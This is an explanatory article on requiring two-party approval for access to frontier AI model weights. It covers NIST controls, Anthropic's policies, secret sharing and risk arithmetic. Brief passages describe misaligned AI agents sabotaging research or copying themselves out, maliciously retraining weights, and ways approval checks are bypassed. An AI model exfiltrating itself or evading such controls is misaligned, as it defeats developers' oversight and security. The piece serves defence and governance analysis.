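# Multi-Party Authorization for Access to Frontier Model Weights

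## What is multi-party authorization, and why use it for model weights?

Multi-party authorization is a security rule under which a computer system carries out a sensitive action only after at least two authorized parties agree to it. One party, the requester, asks for the action, and a separate party, the approver, grants or refuses the request. Banks and nuclear weapons sites have used versions of the rule for decades, and some AI developers now apply it to the weights of their most capable models.

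### The weights, and who could take them

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the developer's computers turn the text into numbers, combine those with the weights through a long series of calculations, and turn the result back into text. The weights are the product of the developer's spending on chips, data and months of training, so a copy of them is for most purposes a copy of the model.

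Many of a developer's safeguards, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and the power to close accounts, are part of the service around the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other machines without those safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A company can change a leaked password, but it can't recall or disable a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's hardware. The copy works as well as the original, and the thief can copy it again. Nearly all the protection therefore has to work before the weights leave the developer's systems.

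An outsider who wants the weights must first find a way in. RAND (2024), an American research organization, counted 38 distinct attack vectors, from simple social engineering to a military takeover of the site. An insider has already passed many of those obstacles. Insiders include anyone with legitimate access who could misuse it, or whose account somebody else could misuse. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security requirements, lists misuse by authorized users alongside misuse by outsiders who have compromised an account. It makes sense to group the two because an engineer who means to sell the weights and an honest engineer whose laptop is controlled by a foreign intelligence service can send the same commands with the same credentials.

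RAND recommends giving fewer people access to the weights, keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, and running an insider threat program. It reported in May 2024 that none of its priority measures was in wide use. Even with a shorter access list, someone still has to repair the storage and load new models, and each person on the list can still act alone. Background checks help only partly, because a private company cannot investigate its staff as a government can. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, gives this limit as a reason why requiring two people matters so much. The people who do the vetting also have to be vetted, a regress that Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, expresses with the old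 Latin question of who guards the guardians. Multi-party authorization prevents even the people a company has decided to trust from acting alone.

### How the rule works

Google Workspace's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes this mechanism in an ordinary office product. The feature requires one administrator to approve certain actions that another starts. Suppose an administrator wants to configure single sign-on with an outside company, so that staff log in through that company's service. This setting is dangerous because whoever runs the service may be able to log in as anyone. With the feature on, her change takes effect only if a second administrator approves it. A thief who has stolen her password would need the same approval.

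With weights, the sensitive action might be copying the file to another machine, opening a session on a server that holds it, or adding a name to the list of people who may do either. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) uses the phrase "multi-party authorization" for this, also calls it two-party control, and compares it to a vault that opens only for two people with two keys. Large technology companies had reasons to want something similar before model weights became a security concern. Google's book on building secure systems sets a goal of removing direct human access to production roles, the permissions that let someone change live services. Staff would act through automated tools instead, and Google lists resilient multi-party approval among the requirements.

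Multi-party authorization is older than computers. Pedersen found that in 1855 a British railway company was carrying gold coin towards Paris in safes with two locks, each of which needed a different key. People often trace the idea to the Cold War, a century later, when two officers with two keys were needed for a launch.

The formal definition of multi-party authorization most often used in American security work is NIST's AC-3(2), which NIST calls dual authorization. "AC" is the access control family, 3 is the requirement to enforce access decisions, and the 2 in brackets marks an optional strengthening of that requirement. Under AC-3(2), an organization enforces dual authorization for whatever privileged commands or other actions it chooses to list. NIST explains that such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute." The wording doesn't mention model weights,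 and an organization could adopt AC-3(2) while leaving weights off its list.

To make collusion harder, NIST suggests that organizations "consider rotating dual authorization duties", so that a dishonest requester cannot count on reaching the same friendly approver every time. It also advises them to weigh the risk of requiring dual authorization "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety", since an urgent repair can be delayed if the second approver is asleep. One option, which NIST describes elsewhere in the catalogue, is an override that defined people may use in defined circumstances and that leaves an audit record. Such an override also bypasses the second approver, so it matters a good deal who can invoke it.

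### Rules that resemble it

**Separation of duties** divides a job into steps and gives the steps to different people, whereas multi-party authorization puts two people on the same step. In NIST's example of separation of duties, security staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit functions. Each person still performs their own step alone. If one administrator's step is moving weights between data centers, she can move them without asking anybody and without violating the company's separation of duties.

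**Two-person integrity** is a physical rule that two authorized people must be present whenever anyone enters a protected area or handles a protected object. Thiergart and colleagues would apply it to the hardened rooms that house the most sensitive systems. Because both people are in the room, they can watch what happens there. An approver in a software workflow may be in another city, may look at the request for only half a minute, and usually sees nothing of what happens after approval unless a further control supplies monitoring.

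**Multi-factor login** makes one person prove their identity twice, for example with a password and then a code from a phone. It protects well against a stolen password, but it does not stop an employee who logs in as herself and intends to steal the weights.

NIST uses the terms for these controls inconsistently. AC-3(2) gives "two-person control" as another term for dual authorization, but NIST's glossary entry *two-person control* describes the physical rule, the continuous surveillance of material by at least two authorized individuals. NIST's glossary entry *dual authorization* requires two people to be present and to act, while AC-3(2) requires only their approval. Because the terms vary in meaning, someone reading a company's policy has to look at what it requires the two people to do.

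### What the rule takes for granted

A second approval adds security only if the parties are distinct, are unlikely to fail together, and can each understand the request and refuse it.

The railway's safes failed on distinctness because one man could turn both keys, even though the locks worked as designed. According to the thief Edward Ager's confession, which Pedersen recounts, a railway employee gave him a wax impression of one key, and Ager made an impression of the other himself from a key kept in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone. The modern equivalent is a person who controls two accounts, or an administrator who can create a second account and approve her own request from it.

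The assumption about joint failure largely determines the calculated risk. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, states the general principle that malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than misconduct by one person alone. To use invented numbers, if an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting any given employee, and the chances are independent, the chance of corrupting both a particular requester and a particular approver is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 500 chance of a single event that compromises both of them, such as malware that spreads through the company's laptops, the total risk rises to about 1 in 500. The value of a second approver therefore depends mainly on how many such common causes there are.

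Robbers have created a common cause of failure by coercing both keyholders. According to Pedersen, in the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, a dishonest employee told an armed gang which two guards held the vault keys and each knew part of the combination. The gang poured a flammable liquid over both guards and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, kidnappers took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials who had keys to the vault, and the two men let the robbers in to take £26.5 million.

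The last assumption comes closest to NIST's own wording. Its glossary entry for dual authorization wants each person to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. Some fields go further: Pedersen quotes a military paper on biosecurity that asks for two people of equal experience, training and qualification. An approver who receives the words "cluster access, debugging" and knows nothing about the cluster has no basis for a decision, and will probably say yes. NIST's wording covers detection and leaves out refusal, but refusal has to be there too. An approver may understand perfectly well that a request is wrong and still pass it because the requester is his manager, or because saying no would delay a launch. (The Brink's-Mat guards understood their situation completely.)

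### Why AI agents complicate it

All three assumptions were developed with people in mind. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code and calling other systems. An engineer might tell one to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The agent reads the logs, writes a test, runs it, looks at the result and tries something else, possibly for hours, with no person choosing the individual steps. It needs access through an account to do this. Sometimes it uses the engineer's credentials, and sometimes it has a machine identity, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person.

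Developers have reason to run many agents on their internal systems, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, which agents can attempt in parallel and overnight. Thiergart and colleagues design their draft standard chiefly for a laboratory close to fully automating its own research, in which models write and execute the experiments, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. They argue that a frontier model at that stage is more valuable for research inside the company than for serving customers. The developer therefore wants agents working near its most valuable files. The draft classes models that are compromised, or misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), as "a distinct form of insider threat", and says they may sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

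An agent can request access to the weights like any other program. In the parent control, AC-3, NIST already includes "processes acting on behalf of users" among the parties whose access a system must govern. If a person decides on the request, someone other than the agent can still refuse it. But that person may not understand what the agent is requesting, or may not be able to keep up if it makes two hundred requests a day.

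The other question is whether an agent may approve requests. AC-3(2) refers to two authorized individuals, and the glossary to authorized persons, so an agent approver fits the wording badly at best. The decision to refuse a request would also depend on a model's judgment. If the requester is a second copy of the same model, it is unclear whether there are two distinct parties, and a flaw in one copy, or a trick that works on it, may well carry over to the other. A developer can let agents file requests but reserve every approval for a person.

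## How does a request to touch the weights get approved?

Suppose one of Anthropic's servers is producing garbled text from a model that works normally everywhere else. An engineer suspects a damaged copy of the weights and wants to open a session on the machine that holds it. She had access to the same machine last week, but that access has expired, so she has to request it again.

The engineer and her fault are fictional, but the steps she must follow come from *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published in May 2025 alongside its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a tier of safeguards, and two-party control is one of more than 100 security controls the company added to reach that tier.

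### One request from start to finish

The engineer first authenticates with a physical security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop. The key answers a challenge from the login system using a secret that never leaves the key. Each key works only with specific web domains, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful from it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gives this detail and adds that only company-managed devices with explicit approval can log in to systems containing weights. An attacker who has her password therefore still lacks her key and an approved device.

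She then has to justify her request. Anthropic hasn't published the form she would fill in or said how much detail it requires. A helpful justification would name the server, the fault and how long the check should take, so the approver could compare the reason with the access she wants.

Next, a second party has to authorize the request when she makes it. This rules out blanket approval, such as a manager signing in January for everything the team does until June, which would amount to standing access (permission that lasts until someone removes it). In the February 2026 report, the second party is "a second employee". Anthropic doesn't specify whether that employee must come from another team, what they see on screen, or how often approvers refuse.

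If the approver agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited period, after which it expires automatically. Anthropic doesn't say how long the period is. Expiry makes it less likely that a stolen account will have access to the weights. In a hypothetical example, if 50 people had standing access, they would have a combined 8,400 hours of access a week. If each person instead had access only for the two hours a week they needed, the total would fall to 100 hours, and an intruder who took over one of the accounts at a random moment would have a 1 in 84 chance of finding it with access.

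Expiry also makes monitoring easier, which Anthropic lists as a benefit of the system. When nobody has access by default, a session on a weight server with no matching approval is suspicious in itself. The security team would otherwise have to pick out a theft from many ordinary-looking sessions by, say, fifty people who can log in whenever they like.

This procedure still has a gap. Malware on the engineer's laptop can wait until she makes a legitimate request and a colleague approves it in good faith, then send its own commands through the open session. The attacker needs to compromise only one person. Anthropic claims only that the control makes the compromise of any one account "less likely to result in exposure to model weights." The company also requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen credential stays useful but doesn't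 help much if the malware is still on the laptop when she logs in again.

### How the design has changed since 2023

Anthropic had set out the design in broader terms in July 2023, almost two years earlier. No person would have persistent access to production-critical environments, the systems the live service depends on. Anyone who needed to get in would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The company wanted every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models to work this way, and it argued that even new laboratories without a large company's resources could build such controls. Anthropic was still building its own version at the time.

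In the May 2025 announcement that accompanied Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described two-party authorization as a best practice that other security-conscious organizations had already established. It singled out egress limits as the control more specific to protecting weights.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has achieved the 2023 goal of no persistent access. The May 2025 report defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. The February 2026 report uses the same definition. This doesn't prove that some employees kept persistent access, because that category could be empty, but an outsider can't conclude from either report that persistent access has ended.

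Anthropic also withholds the exceptions. In the February 2026 risk report, the entry for two-party control has a footnote that the company partly redacted for public safety. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, two-party approval was still among the ten listed controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There are decent reasons to keep a security system's weak points out of print, but as a result the public knows very little about any route to the weights except the normal one.

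### Which actions need approval

The engineer in the example wants to read the weights. Other people may need to copy, export, or modify them, or to change the rules for who may do these things. One approval rule can't serve all five actions well, because they can cause different kinds of damage and the approver needs different information to judge each one.

Machines account for most access to the weights, because every server that answers customers' questions has to load them into memory. No developer could ask a person to approve each restart, so a sensible rule fixes in advance which programs may load the weights and on which computers. People should rarely need access, so it is practical to approve each session individually. Letting their access expire works well, provided that they can't take any data away with them.

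If an approver allows a copy of the weights for two hours, the copy can in practice be kept indefinitely unless the approval also specifies where it goes and when it must be deleted. Anthropic limits this risk with a technical restriction that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, regardless of what the approver thought they were approving.

Exporting takes the weights outside the perimeter, and no later decision can reverse it. Some exports are legitimate, such as when a developer installs a model in a partner's data center. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including approval of access for model deployments. An egress limit slows illegitimate exports, because a thief has to send a very large file through the network. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could remove a 2-terabyte model (a size chosen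 only for illustration) in about 27 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to get the rates low enough to make theft before detection very difficult.

The stricter alternative is to remove the outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future".

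An attacker who modifies the weights doesn't need to take them anywhere, so an egress limit won't stop him. He might retrain a model to write subtly insecure code for certain customers, and leave the altered file where the original was. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) lists malicious modification alongside theft in its definition of a critical safety incident. Modifications are also harder to approve, because nobody can tell what a change will do by looking at billions of numbers. The approver has to judge how the new file was produced, by checking which training run it came from and whether its digital signature matches.

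Anthropic's 2025 report describes similar controls for repositories that hold weights and security software. Some changes need extra reviewers, every change must carry a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own the critical parts. The company has since built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Such a check could expose a swapped file even if the person who swapped it bypassed the approval system.

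Changing the access rules is the most dangerous of the five actions, although it doesn't touch the weights. Someone who can add a name to the list of approvers, extend a grant from two hours to two years, or exempt one server from the policy can then obtain everything else. A rule change therefore needs at least as much protection as an export. It makes sense to choose an approver from outside the group that benefits, notify all existing approvers, and wait perhaps a day before the change takes effect. The delay does little harm, since people seldom need a new access policy urgently.

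### Emergency access

People sometimes need access urgently, when the approval software may be broken or no approver may answer the phone. The usual form of NIST's audited override is a "break-glass" account, named after the glass over a fire alarm. Using it immediately alerts several other people. The permission expires after a short time, someone who wasn't involved reviews the record the next day, and the company replaces the credential.

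These measures work well for most computer systems because most damage is repairable. If an administrator misuses an emergency account to alter a payroll database, the company can restore yesterday's version, but a review the next morning can't bring back stolen weights. An emergency route to the weights should therefore be narrower than the normal one. It could allow an engineer to restart a service or restore a server from an existing copy without allowing her to export anything, since few outages are likely to require sending the weights outside the company.

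A developer can also require a second person's approval but be flexible about who gives it. If the usual approver is asleep, the system can send the request to an on-call approver in another time zone. Anyone on the security team should be able to cut off access without a second person's approval, because a mistaken cut-off causes an outage while a mistaken grant may cause a theft.

An attacker can also create the emergency. If the system lets people in whenever the approval service is down, an attacker can get in by crashing that service. It is safer to block access when the service is down, but the company then has to accept that a software fault will sometimes lock out its own engineers.

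Anthropic's 2025 report doesn't describe an emergency route. It does list "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as ongoing work, so some exceptions or bypasses existed in May 2025, but Anthropic didn't say how many there were or what they were for.

### Approval software and split keys

The exceptions are possible because of how the rule is enforced. In an approval workflow, a program receives the engineer's request, sends it to an approver, and records the answer. If the approver says yes, the program issues a temporary credential, and the storage system releases the data to anyone who presents it. The storage system doesn't check who made or approved the request, and relies on the program for that.

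Whoever administers the approval software can override the two-person rule. An administrator may be able to mark a request as approved in the database, issue a credential directly, or configure the storage system to accept requests from another program. A developer can require two people for these administrative actions as well, but other software then enforces that requirement, and somebody administers that software too. The developer can add more layers of approval and more alarms, but usually a person or small group still has enough control to get around them.

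Cryptography can require two people to act together without relying on a trusted administrator. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key into n pieces, called shares, so that any k of the holders can rebuild it but fewer than k cannot. This arrangement is called a k-of-n quorum. The developer only has to split the key, a single number of about 77 digits, rather than the weights, which may run to terabytes.

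The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a 2-of-3 quorum it relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret key is 42. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

y = 42 + 5x.

The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, where x = 0. Each holder receives one other point on the line:

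- Alice gets x = 1, y = 47.
- Bashir gets x = 2, y = 52.
- Chen gets x = 3, y = 57.

The organizer then destroys the slope and the original key. If Alice and Chen meet, they see that y rises by 10 while x rises by 2, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from Alice's point gives 47 − 5 = 42, the key. Alice and Bashir would get the same answer, as would Bashir and Chen.

Bashir alone can't determine the secret, because infinitely many lines pass through his point. With a slope of 1 the secret would be 50, and with a slope of 20 it would be 12. But in this simple version, if he knows that the slope and the secret are non-negative whole numbers, he can work out that the secret is an even number no larger than 52, because it equals 52 minus twice the slope. Real schemes remove this leak by doing the arithmetic on a "clock" with a prime number of hours. On a clock of 101 hours, counting from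 0 to 100, each of the 101 possible slopes gives a different secret. Since the organizer picked the slope at random, all 101 secrets are equally likely, and Bashir learns nothing about the secret from his share. For an actual key, the prime has to be larger than the largest possible key.

For larger quorums, the organizer uses a curve. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola lets any three holders rebuild the key. In general, for a quorum of k holders, the organizer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

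The choice of k and n is a compromise between the risk of theft and the risk of lockout. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of having been compromised and a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given night. If there are two holders and the scheme needs both, thieves have a 0.01% chance of obtaining the key, and the company can't open its own files on 19% of nights. A 2-of-3 scheme raises the risk of theft to about 0.03% and cuts the risk of lockout to 2.8%. A 3-of-5 scheme lowers both, to about 0.001% and 0.9%, but the company has to find five trustworthy people and bring three of them together every time.

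Unlike in the workflow, an administrator can't override the quorum by editing a database, because the key isn't stored there. This protection lasts only until two holders rebuild the key. The whole key then exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep it and never need the quorum again. Developers can reduce this risk by rebuilding the key inside tamper-resistant hardware, or by using threshold decryption, in which each holder's device does part of the calculation and no device ever has the complete key. Neither method protects the weights after decryption. Splitting the key also doesn't impose the two-hour limit or require the written reason, so the developer still needs software for those.

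When a model runs for customers, thousands of servers may need the decrypted weights at all hours, and the service would hardly run if three people had to meet before each restart. An automated key service therefore has to release keys to approved servers, but that service has administrators, which brings back the problem with the workflow. A quorum suits rare, very serious actions, such as opening an offline backup or changing the access rules, while a workflow suits the engineer with the garbled server. Anthropic says that its system "automates" the requirement for a second party, which sounds like a workflow, and it doesn't mention split keys in its public descriptions.

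### Why the length of the access list matters

Both methods depend on how many people can take part. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 50 people have access to the weights and that an attacker compromises each of them independently with probability 1%. The chance that all 50 remain honest and secure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60.5%. The chance of at least one compromise is the rest:

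1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%.

If one person can act alone, this is the chance that an attacker can reach the weights. If the system demands two people, the attacker needs at least two compromises. To find that probability we also subtract the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.99^50 − (50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49) ≈ 8.9%.

The same calculation for a list of 10 people gives much lower figures.

| | 50 people | 10 people |
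|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised (enough if people can act alone) | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| At least two compromised (needed under a two-person rule) | 8.9% | 0.4% |

Adding a second approver to the 50-person list reduces the risk by a factor of about 4.4. Shortening the list to 10 people without adding an approver reduces it by a factor of about 4.1. Doing both reduces it by a factor of about 93, compared with 18 if the two effects simply multiplied. The combined effect is larger because it takes two people to defeat a two-person rule, and shortening the list cuts the number of possible pairs from 1,225 to 45, a factor of about 27.

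In the calculation, any two people on the list can approve each other's requests. A developer that can't cut its list to ten can get some of the same benefit by limiting who may approve. With 50 requesters and a separate group of five approvers, an attacker needs a corrupt person in each group, and the chance that both groups contain one is about 1.9% instead of 8.9%. Rotating approvers, as NIST suggests, also helps. If exactly two of the 50 are corrupt and the system picks the approver at random, a corrupt requester has a 1 in 49 chance of being assigned the other, and each failed attempt shows a bad request to an honest colleague.

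The figures leave out common causes of failure and malware that waits for a legitimate approval. They are best used to compare arrangements, and 0.4% is not an estimate of a real company's risk.

They also depend on the list including everyone who can get access to the weights. Suppose that ten researchers are subject to the two-person rule, but 40 other employees administer the storage, the cloud accounts and the approval software, and each of them could bypass the rule alone. If each administrator has the same 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker has compromised at least one of them is about 33%. The company could accurately report that only ten people can request access to the weights, but that report would leave out the 40 administrators.

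## What do AI developers' published policies commit them to?

Anthropic's reports on two-party control describe what the company was doing when it published them, but don't commit it to continuing. Any such commitments are mostly in a developer's frontier safety framework, which explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar.

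Most of what developers have published about second approvers either describes their current practice or gives examples of controls they might use. Unlike a control they have promised, developers can drop these without breaking a commitment, although a description of current practice would then be out of date.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to a list of "security themes" for models at ASL-3. One theme was that insider threat programs should "require multi-party controls", but Anthropic did not specify which actions would need a second person. Another was that staff should access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Anthropic promised a fuller list of measures once RAND had published its report on securing weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic had not published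 the list by October.

In version 2.0 of the policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic (2024) replaced the themes with a required outcome: the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." To show this, it would have to map the likely attacks, follow recognized security frameworks, plan audits, and account for models running on a partner's systems. It expected its access controls to include "weight access minimization and monitoring", a phrase that version 2.2 kept in May 2025. Requiring a second approver is one way to minimize access, but giving fewer people access would satisfy the phrase equally well.

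On the same day in October 2024, on a web page separate from its policy, Anthropic (2026) posted a plan for its future ASL-3 safeguards that included using multi-party authorization to eliminate persistent, high-privilege access to weights. The plan contained nearly all the steps of two-party control, seven months before Anthropic reported having it, and would also have limited people to the permissions their jobs required. But Anthropic labeled the plan "non-binding", so it could have dropped any part of it without breaching the policy.

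There is a reasonable case for keeping particular controls out of a binding text. Nobody knew in 2024 which measures would work best against the theft of weights, and a company tied to a fixed list might have its engineers work on a control that something better had made obsolete. Version 2.0 was also more precise than version 1.0 about which attackers Anthropic had to withstand. But an outcome is harder to check than a named control. An auditor can establish whether one employee can open the weights alone, whereas deciding whether they are "highly protected against most attackers" requires judgment. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) made that judgment. An outcome standard needs stronger outside auditing before the public can learn as much from it as from a named control.

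In its May 2025 implementation report, Anthropic again named the control and described it as already built. The requirement applied to "any employee needing access to model weights", which covers senior and junior staff but not programs or AI agents. Anthropic also wrote that it might turn off the ASL-3 measures if a model proved not to need them. This could happen with Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had applied the measures to it as a precaution, without having determined that the model required them.

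### Which insiders the 2025 standard left out

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working under the direction of a government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded two larger groups, sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, and committed Anthropic to robust controls only against what it called basic insider risk.

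Anthropic defined basic and sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill or motive. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to those systems. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Under these definitions, a new engineer who can request two hours on a weight server is a sophisticated insider. A trained spy in the sales department who can't request access to those systems is a basic insider, unless she counts as state-compromised.

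Anyone who can use the two-party control system to request access to the weights is by definition a sophisticated insider, and so falls outside the standard that the system was built to meet. The engineer with the garbled server is one of them. She still needs an approver, but Anthropic didn't have to show that this would stop her from stealing the weights, only that they were protected against a criminal group that had taken over her account, which two-party control helps with. The distinction is easy to miss in the main text of the standard, which lists "internal employees" among the groups in scope, because the exclusion is in a footnote to those words.

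Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard was meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In Anthropic's analysis, that danger depends on many people having an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. Because only a few employees might be able to steal the weights, Anthropic thought they did not change the risk much. For models that could automate AI research, its main concern was that the AI systems themselves would sabotage work inside the company, which generally did not involve weight theft.

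I don't think the first reason is as strong as it looks on paper, though that is a matter of odds.

Anthropic's argument holds if the thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. But an employee who posted the file on a public website would give everyone a model without safeguards at once, which is the outcome Anthropic feared from jailbreaks. Anthropic could answer that this is much less likely than a jailbreak because so few people can access the file, but the changelog has no figures for either risk.

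The second reason concerns sabotage from inside by an AI system, which may itself have access to machines that process weights. Anthropic didn't say in 2025 whether an AI agent could be an "insider". Critics have separately disputed whether the standard covers staff at the cloud companies that host the weights, as in the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

### What Anthropic's 2026 policy promises

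Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that early versions of the policy consisted of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe.

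Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, doesn't mention two-party control or multi-party authorization. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which it says include "a number of noteworthy security controls". The policy links to a 2025 announcement that lists two-party control among them. Anthropic may change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust, so it could replace the second approver with something it considered just as good.

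The rewrite also turned the security outcome from a binding commitment into a goal. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to achieve the outcome but could choose its controls. Now it promises that its protections will be at least as rigorous as before. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers, but that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against attackers who keep adapting. That caveat is realistic, but the new promise makes the 2025 controls more important, because they are the baseline for judging whether later protections are as rigorous.

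Anthropic's strongest commitment to two-party control comes from its rules on Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep its practice consistent with that description or track and report noteworthy changes. The February 2026 report describes two-party control, and the August report still listed it, according to the security blogger's reading. Dropping the control without reporting it would therefore break the policy, provided Anthropic considers the change noteworthy. Anthropic could still drop it openly, although it has said it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

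#### Malicious insiders and AI systems

The 2026 policy's standard for insiders is much more demanding than the 2025 footnote's. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" should not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. Developers would probably need controls or monitoring strong enough to restrict the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Requiring a second approver would be an obvious control, if the chief executive couldn't overrule the approver.

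But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. It has made two conditional promises that could commit it to acting on the recommendation, though neither applies in a close race against less careful companies. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of every competitor in building a model of this kind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained their risks, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection.

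Anthropic's plan for that stage relies more on surveillance than on approval. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for, among other things, worrying behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The roadmap's target date is January 1, 2027. AI systems now count as possible insiders, which answers part of the question left open in 2025. Anthropic doesn't say in the policy that an AI agent needs another party's approval to access the weights.

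Anthropic considered a project that might have reduced the need for approvals. In February 2026 it listed candidates for ambitious security research, now archived in its *Previous goals* (2026). One was a trial system in which all work with the models, including internal research and training, would go through programming interfaces, without direct access to the raw weights. Another was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles. By April the company had chosen two other projects, a prototype of its infrastructure under extreme security and a method of checking which weights produced an output. The interface project would have shortened the list of people with access. In the earlier example, cutting the list from 50 people to ten reduced the risk about as much as adding a second approver.

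#### How much did the rewrite weaken?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, Zvi concluded that the new version of the policy left Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He noted that the roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments, but he didn't think that what Anthropic calls commitments were really commitments either. GovAI was more sympathetic and argued that it was better for the company to be honest about constraints than to keep promises it wouldn't follow in practice. However, it worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

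For access to weights, version 3 removed less than this debate might suggest, because the binding text had already stopped naming multi-party controls in October 2024. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its duty to reach a stated level of protection before training or deploying a dangerous model and added a duty to report changes. Outsiders are probably slightly better able than in 2025 to find out whether the second approver still exists, but they have lost some assurance that the weights are safe.

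### Who checks Anthropic

The 2025 standard required Anthropic to plan independent checks of its threat analysis, tests by expert attackers, and an audit of whether a sample of its controls worked in practice. For two-party control, an auditor could draw fifty sessions from the weight servers' logs and look for a matching approval for each one. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined its initial design and suggested important improvements. It also held several security certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The report doesn't include an auditor's finding about two-party control.

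Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee Anthropic, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a report came out late, but doesn't assess whether the safeguards in it work.

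Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions, or if the Trust asks for a review. The reviewers then see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. This matters for two-party control because Anthropic has redacted some of the caveats on its security controls. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

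In the only relevant outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the reviewer publicly disagreed with the company. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research. METR had access to unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section METR reviewed concerned automated research, not access to the weights.

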